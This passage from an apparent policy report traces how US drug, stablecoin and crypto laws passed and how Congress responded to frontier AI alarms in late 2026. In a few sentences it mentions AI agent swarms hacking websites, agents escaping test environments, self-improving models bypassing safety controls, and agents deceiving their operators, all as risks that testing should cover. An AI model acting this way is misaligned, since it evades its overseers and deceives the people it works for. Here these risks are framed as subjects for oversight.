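Kefauver, whose bill was losing momentum, alerted the press, and on July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story on Kelsey by Morton Mintz. The harm in Europe had been known for eight months, but it became a political event in Washington only when Kefauver helped publicize it. The Judiciary Committee issued a second report with stronger amendments on August 21. The Senate passed the bill 78 to 0 on August 23, and the House approved the final text 347 to 0 on October 4, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. Kennedy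 signed it on October 10.

| | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Already in a pending bill | Rules on cosmetics, labels and food standards | Proof that drugs work, generic names, advertising rules |
| Added after the disaster | Safety review of new drugs before sale | Power to require animal tests before human trials; consent from trial patients |
| Lost before passage | FDA control of advertising | Licensing of drug patents to competitors |

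The best-known requirement of the 1962 law, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Kelsey had blocked the drug using the safety powers of the 1938 law. The effectiveness requirement was included because Kefauver objected to companies selling trivial variations on old drugs with inflated claims. The rules on experimental drugs addressed the thalidomide case much more directly. The final law left out the price controls that had started the effort. The Senate defeated Kefauver's attempt to restore patent licensing on the day it passed the bill, and Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) predicted that the law might even raise some prices by a few cents.

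The committees' rival claims to jurisdiction did little harm once both chambers wanted a law. Harris's committee and Judiciary each had a bill ready, and the final act carried Kefauver's bill number and both men's names. The act moved regulation of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA, partly reversing the 1938 settlement.

Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Rankin and Cohen, thought that Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide. The votes support this view, since the bill went from a hostile rewrite in June to unanimous passage in August. But the ideas predated the disaster. The FDA had for years considered effectiveness when judging drugs for grave diseases, because a dangerous drug was acceptable only if it did enough good. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes officials who worked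 to exploit opportunities to expand their influence. By that account, the agency helped decide how each crisis would be used.

### Why these disasters produced laws

Harm alone had not been enough to change the law. Banbar also led to deaths, but a diabetic who took it died of diabetes, so a jury could doubt that Banbar was to blame. Prosecutors had similar trouble convincing juries that tiny amounts of insecticide on fruit were dangerous. But the sulfanilamide victims had all taken the same product, and animal tests or a search of published research would have shown that its solvent was poisonous. Thalidomide's injuries were just as hard to dispute, and photographs of the children showed them to people who did not follow the hearings.

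Congress could also give new duties to an existing agency. The FDA had inspectors who could trace 240 gallons of medicine across the country, and its staff helped write both laws. Lawmakers did not have to decide whether to create a regulator, as they had to for recombinant DNA in 1977. The bill pending in 1937 lacked the right remedy, but its sponsors were able to add one within months because the bill already had a committee and a sponsor in each chamber.

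Timing mattered as well, because each disaster helped pass a bill that had already lost the part its strongest opponents could not accept. The 1936 bill failed over advertising. If the elixir had killed people that spring, the House might have given way or might simply have passed a narrow law on new drugs. By 1938 Lea had removed the advertising obstacle. In 1962 the committee had already taken out the patent provisions that drug companies feared most.

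## Stablecoins: the technology law passed in 2025

On July 18, 2025, President Trump signed the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act, or GENIUS Act, the first federal law written for stablecoins. People use these digital tokens, usually worth one dollar each, mainly to trade other cryptocurrencies and move money between countries. Stablecoin companies had spent years asking Congress to regulate them, unlike the drug companies, which fought much of what became the 1962 law.

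A day earlier the House had passed a broader bill on the rest of the crypto market, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act. The same industry and president supported it, but the Senate had still not passed it in early December 2026. The GENIUS Act needed approval from one committee in each chamber and the Clarity Act needed approval from two in each, so comparing them is a good test of the turf explanation.

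### What the GENIUS Act requires

Nobody may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States without approval from a federal or state regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), an application counts as approved if the regulator does not act on it within 120 days, a rule similar to one in the 1938 drug law.

For every dollar of tokens, an approved issuer must hold at least one dollar of safe assets, such as cash, deposits at insured banks or short-term Treasury bills. It must publish regular reports on these reserves, certified by its executives and examined by an outside accounting firm. Issuers with more than $50 billion in tokens must also produce audited annual accounts. All issuers must follow federal rules against money laundering. If an issuer goes bankrupt, its token holders have first claim on its assets, but the government does not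 insure the tokens.

The act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest to token holders. Banks had worried that customers would otherwise move their deposits into stablecoins. But the act does not stop crypto exchanges from paying interest on the stablecoins their customers hold, which later became a major point of dispute.

Under the *GENIUS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), anyone who knowingly issues a payment stablecoin without approval faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, up to five years in prison, or both. Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop selling unapproved ones.

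Congress gave these duties to existing regulators. A bank's usual federal regulator also supervises its stablecoin subsidiary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that oversees national banks, supervises nonbank companies that choose federal oversight. Nonbank companies with less than $10 billion in tokens outstanding can choose a state regulator instead, and still operate nationwide, if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. Above $10 billion, they move to the federal regime unless they get a waiver.

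Disagreement over state versus federal oversight had been an obstacle to stablecoin legislation in the previous Congress, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *A stablecoin bill is first out of the gate*. The compromise let states keep a role but not set looser standards. Congress never reached a similar compromise on the privacy bills, partly because many states wanted stricter rules than Congress did, whereas the worry about stablecoins was that states would compete to be lenient.

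The GENIUS Act is a sectoral law that covers one kind of digital asset, but within that sector it sets general duties, names the responsible agencies and provides for enforcement. Its main rules take effect by January 18, 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

### How the act passed

In May 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin with about $18 billion in circulation, lost nearly all its value within days. That November FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt after secretly lending out its customers' money. These failures gave members of both parties a reason to regulate, and parts of the act respond to them. For example, the act bars companies that hold stablecoins for customers from mixing them with their own funds, with some exceptions.

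But the failures do not explain why Congress acted in 2025. The House Financial Services Committee approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, when the failures were more recent, and that bill never reached the floor. The 2025 act would probably not have covered TerraUSD, because it applies only to tokens that the issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Holders could redeem TerraUSD only for a dollar's worth of Luna, a related cryptocurrency that collapsed at the same time.

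Fairshake, a group of political action committees funded by crypto companies, spent more than $100 million on the 2024 election. About $40 million went to defeating Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of the industry. Brown lost to Bernie Moreno, a Republican who joined the committee and helped write crypto legislation. The money may not have decided the race, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points and Brown lost by less than four. But other Democrats could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry. Fairshake could also reward candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Elissa Slotkin, a first-term Michigan Democrat who voted for the GENIUS Act, had received $10 million in support from a crypto group.

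Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in February 2025. Its cosponsors included Tim Scott of South Carolina, the new Banking chair, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. The Banking Committee reported it in March. Under the bill, payment stablecoins were neither securities nor commodities, so the Agriculture committees, which handle commodity trading, had little basis for claiming jurisdiction.

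The bill still failed its first Senate floor vote on May 8, when a motion to end debate on taking it up lost by 48 to 49. Democrats who had supported the bill wanted stronger rules on money laundering and foreign issuers. They were also uneasy about World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company whose stablecoin an Abu Dhabi investment firm had just agreed to use for a $2 billion deal. Negotiators revised the bill, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune brought it back 11 days later. The Senate passed it on June 17 by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor.

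The House had its own stablecoin bill, but Trump urged it to pass the Senate's text unchanged. House leaders set aside a "Crypto Week" in July for the Senate bill and two other crypto bills, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Some conservatives initially blocked all three on the floor because they wanted a firmer ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve, and Trump met with them to win them over. On July 17 the House passed the Senate's version, the GENIUS Act, by 308 to 122, so the two chambers had nothing left to negotiate.

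### The crypto market bill

The Clarity Act covers most other digital assets. It mainly addresses whether a token is a security, like a share in a company, or a commodity, like wheat or gold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the banking committees oversee, regulates securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates contracts to buy or sell commodities at a later date. The agriculture committees oversee the CFTC because that market began with farm products. The bill would divide crypto regulation between the two agencies, giving the CFTC the larger share.

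In the House, the two committees worked together. Their chairs, French Hill of Financial Services and Glenn Thompson of Agriculture, introduced the bill on May 29, 2025. On June 11 Financial Services approved it 32 to 19 and Agriculture 47 to 6, according to a timeline in PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line*. The House passed it on July 17 by 294 to 134. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 by 279 to 136 but did not advance in the Senate.

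In the Senate, the Banking and Agriculture committees wrote separate texts. Agriculture's chair, John Boozman of Arkansas, began with a bipartisan draft, but his committee approved a later version on January 29, 2026, without Democratic support. Banking had planned to vote two weeks earlier but postponed the markup after Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, said it could not support its draft.

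The main dispute was over the gap in the GENIUS Act that let exchanges pay customers rewards on the stablecoins they held. Exchanges wanted to keep paying these rewards, while banks wanted Congress to stop them. In February the White House brought the two industries together, but they did not reach an agreement, and in March the banks rejected a compromise. The committee approved a bill on May 14 by a vote of 15 to 9. It allowed rewards for using stablecoins but not for simply holding them.

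Democrats also wanted to stop officials from profiting from crypto. The Trump family had taken in more than $2 billion from its crypto ventures, according to *Hopes for key crypto bill fade amid delays, Trump ethics controversy* (Roberts, 2026). The Block, a crypto news site, reported that the Democrats who had voted for the bill in committee told colleagues they would need an ethics provision before it became law.

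On July 22 Senate Republicans released a single text that merged the two committees' work and barred officials from issuing or sponsoring tokens. Transparency International U.S. objected in *Senate's New CLARITY Act Leaves Trump’s Core Crypto Conflicts Unchecked* (2026) that the text did not adequately address the president's existing holdings. Senators Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed making elected officials and judges sell such interests or put them in a blind trust. The White House had not replied by September 10, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026).

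Scott, Boozman and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, released a final 635-page offer on September 13. Two days later the motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans voting against it. Sledge (2026) reported in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* that Gillibrand, who had worked on crypto bills with Lummis for years, voted no hours after lobbying other Democrats to support the bill.

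The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) lists no further vote on the bill as of December 1. Lummis said in November that the text already closed a loophole Democrats had raised. But on December 1, EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reported that two House Democrats were discussing a new version for the next Congress. The current bill lapses on January 3.

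| | GENIUS Act | Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main committees in each chamber | Banking | Banking and Agriculture |
| House passage | 308–122, July 17, 2025 | 294–134, July 17, 2025 |
| First Senate test vote | Failed 48–49, May 8, 2025 | Failed 49–50, September 15, 2026 |
| Senate passage | 68–30, June 17, 2025 | None by December 1, 2026 |

### How much committee division explains

Committee division made little difference in the House. The Clarity Act passed seven weeks after it was introduced, with only 14 fewer votes than the GENIUS Act received the same day. The two chairs had agreed on a text before introducing it, as the committees that divided up privacy legislation did in 2026.

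Divided jurisdiction probably slowed the Senate. A merged text took about ten weeks to produce after the Banking vote, though the ethics talks were also going on during that time. In January the leaders of a third committee, Senate Judiciary, complained that Banking's draft would change a criminal law on money transmission without their review.

But the longest delay after the Senate began voting in committee was the four months between the Banking Committee's canceled markup and the one it eventually held. A dispute between banks and exchanges caused it, and that dispute fell within a single committee's jurisdiction. The Agriculture Committee, supposedly Banking's rival, finished before Banking did. By July, PYMNTS judged that Congress had largely settled how to divide crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, and that ethics and stablecoin rewards were the bigger obstacles.

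Delay mattered because of the election. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had told his party to campaign on corruption, which made it awkward for them to vote for the bill. Ron Hammond, who handles policy for the crypto firm Wintermute, told Roberts in July that "the votes are there, but the election politics are louder." With a single committee, the bill might have reached the floor a few weeks sooner, but it would still have faced the demand for ethics rules in an election year. The sponsors of the GENIUS Act had faced a similar demand in May 2025, but the midterms were then 18 months away.

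The Clarity Act also had more opponents than the GENIUS Act, which gave banks a ban on interest payments by issuers and the right to offer stablecoins through subsidiaries. The broader bill reopened the fight over interest, and some law enforcement groups opposed parts of it too, according to the law firm Steptoe. As with privacy, a wider subject brought in more committees and more opponents, but here the opponents fairly clearly did more damage than the added committees.

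### Whether a law that an industry wants protects the public

Critics suspected that the industry supported these bills because they regulated it too lightly. Thune praised the GENIUS Act's "light-touch approach," according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The act exempts issuers from the capital standards that apply to ordinary banks, and its interest ban is easy to get around. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, warned that it would create a "super highway" for corruption by Trump and let Amazon and Meta issue their own money. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, said that without strong ethics rules it gave "a Congressional seal of approval" to the president selling access.

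The act does let regulators block large technology companies from issuing stablecoins. A publicly traded company outside finance can issue them only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation all agree that it poses no risk to the financial system. The reserve rules and the priority in bankruptcy also give holders protections they did not have under federal law. The criticism on ethics is stronger. The act does little more than require officials to report stablecoin holdings above $5,000, which does not stop a president from owning a stablecoin business while appointing the people who regulate it.

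The Clarity Act's choice of regulator raised the same suspicion. Critics told NPR, in *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), that the industry wanted the CFTC in charge because it is much smaller than the SEC. Industry executives denied this. Patent medicine makers preferred the FTC to the FDA in the 1930s, presumably for a similar reason.

Industry demand can therefore trigger legislation without a new disaster, but the resulting law is likely to suit the companies that asked for it. Demand was not enough to pass the Clarity Act, even though the industry had built up almost $200 million for the midterms by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Coinbase and the banks wanted opposite things, and the president, whose support had helped in 2025, had become the main reason for Democrats to vote no. After the bill's defeat in September, companies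 turned to the SEC and CFTC for rules, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). Friendly regulators could give them some of what they wanted without Congress, at least until the next administration.

AI companies also want Congress to replace state laws with a single national rule. But stablecoin issuers needed a recognized legal status to win over banks and large customers, and they accepted licensing in return. AI developers already sell their models to banks and government agencies without a federal license. Their demand for a law therefore depends mostly on how burdensome state rules become, and they have less reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for one.

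## The push for frontier AI legislation from September to December 2026

The GENIUS Act passed largely because an industry wanted it. Congress came under a different kind of pressure in September 2026, when several people who build frontier AI said publicly that their own products might lead to human extinction. Members of both parties responded within days with letters, proposals and a new caucus.

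### The September alarm

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

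The closest precedent is from 1974, when biologists also raised the alarm about their own field. Paul Berg and his colleagues stopped the experiments that worried them, while the AI companies kept working. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was open to a verifiable pause only if it were "truly global" and included China.

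*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes what members did in the week after the warnings. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their testing bill, S. 2938. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, and said industry-led evaluations were not enough. Ted Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran in July. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, announced a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal framework. On September 15, the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington featured Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders.

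The leaders who control the calendar were less persuaded. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would lose the United States its lead over China. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). He did not, and the House left that week for a six-week recess that ran until after Election Day. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately," NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported, but a minority leader cannot schedule a vote.

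President Trump went further than Johnson, calling the danger a "hoax" on September 14 and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law. Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch the next day, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

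The House therefore had less than two weeks between the first warnings and the recess. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the anthrax letters of 2001 and ten after the Colonial Pipeline attack, so its failure to pass an AI law by the end of September means little. The Senate stayed longer, but as it entered its last week before the elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A better measure of the warnings' effect is whether they brought lawmakers closer to agreeing on a text.

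### How the proposals differed

By late November at least six frontier AI proposals were competing for attention. The table compares four of them.

| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Enforcer | State laws | Committee with the first claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Put advanced models through a federal testing program | Energy Department | No preemption | Senate Commerce |
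| FRONTIER Act, July version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Publish safety frameworks | Commerce Department | Three-year preemption of state laws on AI development | House Energy and Commerce |
| Senate draft (Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz) | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Commerce secretary, with a role for federal courts | Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" | Senate Commerce |
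| Cantwell's framework | Meet federal standards, undergo continuous testing and audits, report incidents | Undecided | No preemption by a weak federal standard | Senate Commerce |

S. 2938 is the oldest of the four and the only one that had both full legislative text and mandatory federal testing. A company that deployed an advanced model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Hawley presented the bill as a modest step that would "put a little more process" around the informal testing the administration was already doing. The bill assigns the testing to the Energy Department, but it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Neither sponsor sits on that committee, so they could do little except write to party leaders.

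Faisal reports that Brett Guthrie, the chair of House Energy and Commerce, said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. In November Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a revised outline of the act that was stricter than their July version. Outside evaluators would have to assess any developer whose yearly revenue exceeds $5 billion. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, that could order a company to correct serious risks it had left unaddressed.

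In September, Trahan had defended putting AI safety in Commerce, saying this would keep it "out in the open" rather than inside the national security agencies. Supporters of the Energy Department could answer that its national laboratories have far more expertise in nuclear weapons, one of the dangers the tests would cover.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, published a six-point AI safety framework on October 7. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, including ways to address loss of control and agents that escape secure test environments. Models that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get closer review. The government and outside groups would share the testing. A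 committee aide suggested that national security experts should test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while an outside tester might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators.

The framework had no legislative text and left penalties for later, but it marked a clear change of position for Cantwell. Earlier in 2026 she had cosponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, under which the institute's AI center would have developed voluntary testing standards.

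Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT), and Don Beyer (D-VA), none of whom sits on Energy and Commerce, published another outline, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. An outline has no bill number or referral, so the three members could still choose an agency, and with it a committee, when they wrote the full text.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in a November headline that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. The commerce, judiciary and government affairs committees would each have some grounds to claim jurisdiction over a bill this broad, but that matters little while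 a Republican president calls the danger a hoax. Casar seemed to accept that the bill would not advance soon when, in November, he named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

Between July and November, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce moved toward mandatory outside testing, but Trump and Johnson did not. The alarm led supporters of regulation to ask for more, which left them further apart from the people whose agreement they needed.

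### The talks on the Senate Commerce Committee

The bill with the best prospects had no public text. Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who had cosponsored the Take It Down Act, were working on it with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. It built on Thune and Klobuchar's AI accountability bill, which the committee had approved in 2024. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

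Within a day, senators were disagreeing over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), which still called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Cantwell, who had commented on earlier drafts but was not part of the negotiations, aired her concerns on social media.

Congressional aides told Reuters that Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would make AI companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Four days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were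 meeting it.

A duty of care lets each company decide how to make its models safe and leaves a regulator or a judge to decide whether it did enough. This keeps technical standards that would soon be out of date out of the statute. But "reasonable" has little settled meaning for a technology this new, and courts usually rule after the harm. These weaknesses may be acceptable for an ordinary product, but they are serious when the risk is mass death, unless the secretary can stop a release before it happens. Cantwell told the Senate on September 15 that she wanted strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards." Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

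On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

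This bill is probably as good a test as Congress will provide of whether committee turf fights block AI legislation. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz all sit on Senate Commerce, and no other committee had to approve the text first. Cruz chaired the committee and Thune controlled the Senate floor, so the bill also avoided the problem that held up the 11 AI bills waiting in the House. It stalled because the parties could not agree on its contents.

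Cruz could have marked up a Republican bill with only Republican votes, as John Boozman did with the crypto market bill in January. He evidently saw little point, since the bill would need 60 votes on the Senate floor. Trump's posts may also have made Republicans less willing to make concessions, though none of the negotiators publicly blamed the posts.

Rivalry did play some part, but it was within the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, was not in the negotiations between the chair and another Democrat on the committee. Within ten days of the standstill, she had published her own principles. She had reacted similarly to the 2022 privacy bill, withholding her support and promoting her own bill. Both times her objections were substantive, and on AI they match her party's usual position on state laws. Still, a single committee with complete control of AI would have included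 the same two Democrats.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the day the Senate standstill became public, Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Two weeks before the signing, Johnson had said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, so the accord was probably the administration's substitute for a bill.

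On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Like these commitments, Cantwell's framework relies on independent audits and the revised FRONTIER Act on outside evaluations. The commitments differ from the bills in what happens to a company that fails an audit or never agrees to one. No statute sets a penalty, and developers outside the six have promised nothing. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the company misled consumers, which is different from showing that a model is dangerous.

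Voluntary measures have both hindered and helped legislation in the past. Congress concluded from the revised research guidelines of 1978 that it could leave genetic engineering alone. Companies benefited from the information-sharing program of 2015, so they later lobbied for its renewal. The accord could make legislation seem less urgent, as the guidelines did. It could equally weaken the argument that outside audits are unworkable, because six large companies will have hired auditors by the time the next Congress starts writing bills. Much depends on whether the January standards are specific enough for a committee to copy.

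### The election and the plans for January

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take control on January 3, 2027. Mesa (2026) writes in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that the party leaned on skepticism of AI to win, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor safety rules did well. If members accept that reading, the lesson is the opposite of the one from 2024, when crypto companies showed Democrats that they could lose a seat by opposing an industry.

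Polls don't help much in choosing among the bills. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and almost every proposal, including the accord, is presented as doing that.

The new Senate majority first debated AI during its leadership race. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced in November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for majority leader. On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates and asked them to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen promised in reply to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, including one to require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. He also wanted a joint committee on AI, while other Democrats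 favored a select committee.

These promises matter more than another bill would, because leaders' priorities seem to have decided which AI bills got a vote from 2023 to 2026. A leadership race is one of the few times when an ordinary senator can ask for floor time and expect an answer. But a leader's interest is not enough, since Schumer gave AI a good deal of attention as majority leader in 2023 and still produced no binding bill.

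Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that House Democrats planned many bills on AI systems and data centers. They had not agreed on what the bills should do. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation. Trahan's and Casar's bills reflect the same split. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker in November by 251 to 11. In September, he had cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, even though her preemption clause was unpopular with some of its members.

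Frank Pallone is the presumptive chair of House Energy and Commerce, and Cantwell is in line to return as chair of Senate Commerce. The two committees with the strongest claim to a frontier bill would then have chairs who want federal oversight. Both are Democrats, which will make negotiating easier, but they did not agree on the 2022 privacy bill.

Trump remains president until January 2029, and Democrats on their own will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Investigations don't need the president's signature, which may make them more attractive. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of inquiries that lawmakers have promised, on subjects from AI companies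 and data centers to Nvidia's sales abroad. In September, a program that one of Jeffries's staffers had built to track members' posts recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill." Jeffries's office said it never used the material, but the recommendation was a sensible forecast of what a majority without the presidency can easily do.

### What the turf reports of November add

In the last week of November, the New York Times reported that turf battles between committees were slowing the bipartisan effort. Faisal, discussing that report, adds that the resulting logjams can stop a bill before it gets a hearing.

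The cases Faisal mentions support that explanation less than the headline suggests. The clearest is the FRONTIER Act, which Guthrie halted in September. He chairs Energy and Commerce, the committee with the strongest claim to the bill, and a chair can refuse to advance such a bill however Congress divides subjects among its committees. Faisal also writes that four frontier AI bills stalled in committee during the last two-year session, but so do most bills on every subject.

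Two of the senators quoted complained instead that Congress is slow. Ruben Gallego of Arizona said that the House and Senate as currently set up could not match the speed of AI, and Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier. Slowness has many causes, including the 60-vote rule and a six-week recess.

A better sign of turf pressure is that the main bills still put different departments, and so different committees, in charge. Competition between committees may also do most of its damage in private, if chairs tell sponsors that they will oppose any bill that gives the lead to a rival. Reporters who talk to staff would hear about such warnings long before they affected a count of referrals, which is a reason to take the Times report seriously.

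Rivalry between committees can delay a broad bill or discourage members from writing one, but it did not stop the bill that came closest to a markup in 2026. By late November, more than two dozen House members had formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Beyer and the Republican Moran, to look for common ground across the competing texts. A caucus cannot report bills, but it can help sponsors agree on one text before a parliamentarian decides where to send it. The chairs of the two House committees did this with the crypto market bill.

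### Chip export controls in the defense bill

Export controls on AI chips have a shorter route to passage, because nobody disputes which committees handle them and members can attach them to the annual defense authorization bill. In November, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Congress to add tighter restrictions to that bill. Both sit on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and the Armed Services Committee, which writes the defense bill. Members of the Solarium Commission used the same combination of seats to pass cybersecurity measures.

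Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23. He had resigned less than two weeks earlier after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese agent. Nvidia's board said it had considered input from senior levels of the US government. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department, and his statement also addressed the export-control legislation in the defense bill.

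Republicans were also critical. Senator John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had weighed in and what they had told the board. The chairs of the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees and the House select committee on China said in a joint statement that Nvidia's internal investigation did not resolve the security questions. The three committees had arranged to interview Huang together on December 1, which suggests that committees with overlapping claims can share a witness when their chairs agree.

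Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. The administration had also acted on its own in late November, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and six others to its list of firms that need a license to receive controlled exports.

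A similar attempt failed a year earlier. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, also from Banks and Warren, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, the White House opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text. Banking's jurisdiction was as clear then as it is now, but in 2026 Nvidia has fewer defenders in both parties. Trump, who claimed credit for Huang's return, would still have to sign the bill, and leaders may not want to risk a veto of the defense authorization over one amendment.

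If the amendment passes, it would slow foreign competitors and make smuggling harder, which would reduce one part of the risk. But it would not regulate frontier models, so a company in California could still train and release a dangerous model without telling the federal government in advance.

### The lame-duck session

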